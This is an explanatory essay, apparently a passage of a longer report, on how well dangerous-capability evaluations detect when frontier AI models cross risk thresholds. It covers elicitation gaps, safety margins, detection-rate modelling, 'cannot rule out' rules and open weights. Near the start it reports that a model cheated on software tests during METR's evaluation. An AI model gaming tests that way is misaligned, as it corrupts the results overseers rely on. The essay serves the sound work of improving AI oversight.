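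Excluding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This judgement is reasonable and probably correct. But it depends heavily on the expectation that a new model will be roughly like the last few, and testers need their own measurements most when that expectation is wrong.

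### What a safety margin has to cover

A developer can allow for weak tests by acting well before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic used to tie its assessment schedule to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the company's scaling policy, describes the rule. Anthropic would do a new full assessment if regular checks showed that, since the last one, effective compute had grown more than fourfold or six months had passed. In the discussion of the post, an Anthropic employee conceded "significant under-elicitation" in earlier tests, but said this didn't matter because the models were far enough from the thresholds.

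A developer can roughly calculate whether a model is far enough below the dangerous level. If scores rise 10 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, a fourfold increase before the next assessment adds 6 points. If full elicitation would add another 15, the developer has to act once a model scores within 21 points of the dangerous level. If its testers elicit the model better, leaving only 5 points to gain, the margin can shrink to 11. Better elicitation costs money, but it keeps the developer from treating many harmless models as dangerous.

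A fixed margin also lasts less time as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold margin lasts between seven and eight months. If the same growth takes only six months, the margin lasts less than four.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has centred on Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the risks are acceptable. The July version includes rules on how to choose outside reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the greater transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. A written argument can take account of evidence that a compute figure leaves out. But a company can also stretch it more easily, because outsiders can't point to a number showing that a new assessment is due.

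### Protocols, early warnings and outsiders

Publishing the elicitation protocol lets other people judge how hard the testers tried. The AI Security Institute gives its researchers a checklist that includes running a baseline and a pilot study, fixing glaring failures, and reporting what worked and what didn't. The International Network wants testers to record every change they made, why, and how it affected the result. Much of its guidance would also apply to tests of agents, but it does not cover the difficulties specific to them. METR wants testers to state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, a second team would then try to improve it.

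All this takes time that developers would rather spend on the next model. Publishing the details can also give attackers a guide to elicitation and put the test questions into future training data.

Early-warning tests take less work. They use an easier version of the dangerous task, which a model should pass before it can do the real one. In an early version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with warning thresholds set low enough to cover the time between tests. The method works only if every dangerous model would pass the easier test, but models often succeed at a hard task and fail an easier one. Once every new model passes, developers can also no longer use the test to tell which models are below the danger threshold.

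Retesting after release deals with elicitation methods that people discover later. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argued for this in 2024. Each new scaffold is a reason to test old models again, so the work never ends. The results are useful only if the developer can still restrict the model.

Outside evaluators are less tempted than the developer to find a model safe, but they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what METR published. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

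### How gaps in testing delay detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how testers might notice, or fail to notice, that AI systems have crossed a threshold. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and let it rise as AI systems improve. The function r(y) describes how sensitive the available tests are at danger level y. If the threshold is at level y*, the probability that testers still haven't detected the crossing when systems reach level 10 is

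C = exp( −∫ r(y) dy )

with the integral running from y* to 10. What counts is the total sensitivity of the tests above the threshold.

If the threshold is 5 and the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, C is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because there was no money for harder tests, C rises to exp(−0.9), or about 41%.

| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing | Average delay when testers notice it |
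|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2 throughout | Less than 0.01% | 0.5 levels |
| Sensitivity 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 levels |
| Sensitivity 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 levels |
| Sensitivity 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.3 levels |

The average delay is shorter in the bottom row than in the second row only because many long delays became misses.

A gap in testing at the threshold delays detection even if the tests beyond it are good. When Bova and colleagues made testing weak up to level 6 and strong afterwards, the average delay grew by about one level. When they moved the threshold up to where testing was already thin, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80%. They recommend dividing the budget between tests for dangers slightly greater than those current models pose and tests for much more severe dangers.

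The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to calculate r(y) for real tests. Bova and colleagues also assume that danger has a single dimension and that tests never give false alarms, though they accept that such assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The general point is still useful because real sets of tests have fewer tests at the highest capability levels. METR's set, for example, has five tasks of 16 hours or more. Developers tend to write tests for the models they have, so the next model will often be in the range with few tests.

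### "Cannot rule out" as a rule

A developer can tighten its safeguards when tests show that a model is dangerous, or whenever tests fail to show that it isn't. OpenAI followed the second rule with Astra in August, when it said it could not rule out the Critical level in cyber. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same data. If a threshold were set at a time horizon of 30 hours, METR's usual scoring would put GPT-5.6 Sol below it, with a best estimate of 11.3 hours. But the interval around that estimate runs up to 40 hours, so METR could not rule out that the model was above the threshold.

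The "cannot rule out" rule encourages developers to test more. A company that has to act only on proof of danger can avoid acting by testing less. If it has to rule the danger out instead, ten failed runs won't be enough, so it has a reason to do 300. The rule still has to specify the elicitation, or the company could do all 300 runs with a bad scaffold.

The price is false alarms. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a rule that flags all 10 along with 30% of the harmless ones. It flags 307 models, and 297 of the alarms are false. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if

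P × H > (1 − P) × c

where P is the chance that a flagged model is dangerous, H is the harm that acting would prevent and c is the cost of a false alarm. Here P is about 3%, so acting pays if missing a dangerous model is at least 30 times as bad as holding back a harmless one. For a risk of mass death compared with a few months' delay, it clearly is.

Those delays still do harm, because hospitals, researchers and people who would use the model to fix security flaws have to wait for it. Frequent false alarms also teach staff to ignore alarms. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to good testing, since a company with a deadline may dismiss a real warning as a false positive and then look for evidence to justify doing so. A company can tolerate many more alarms if each one leads to tighter security and release to vetted customers first than if each one stops the project.

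Taken literally, a requirement to rule out any contribution to human extinction would block every model, even very weak ones, because nobody can rule that out completely. A usable requirement has to specify how confident the developer must be, which users to consider, and how much those users could spend on elicitation.

### Once the weights are public

Goemans and colleagues think the case for releasing a model's weights needs more foresight than the case for a model the developer hosts itself, because a developer can't recall published weights.

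Let Fₜ be the best score that anyone with the weights can get using the methods known at time t. New methods add to the old ones and nobody is forced to give up a method that works, so

Fₜ₊₁ ≥ Fₜ

for as long as copies exist. With a hosted model, the developer can retest when a better scaffold appears, then limit access if the result is bad. With published weights it can retest, but it can't do much about the answer. The as-tested threshold describes the model on the day of the test. The fully elicited threshold, including methods that people have yet to invent, describes what the developer has released for good. Theft has the same effect, so a developer with weak security should plan for it too.

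There is a limit to how much elicitation can improve a model with fixed weights, and beyond some point training a new model costs less than improving an old one. By the time someone works out how to make an old model dangerous, newer models may offer the same ability more easily, so the old weights would add little risk. That holds only if the newer models are just as available to the same people. If the newer models are monitored and refuse dangerous requests, the old downloadable model may be the best tool an attacker can get.
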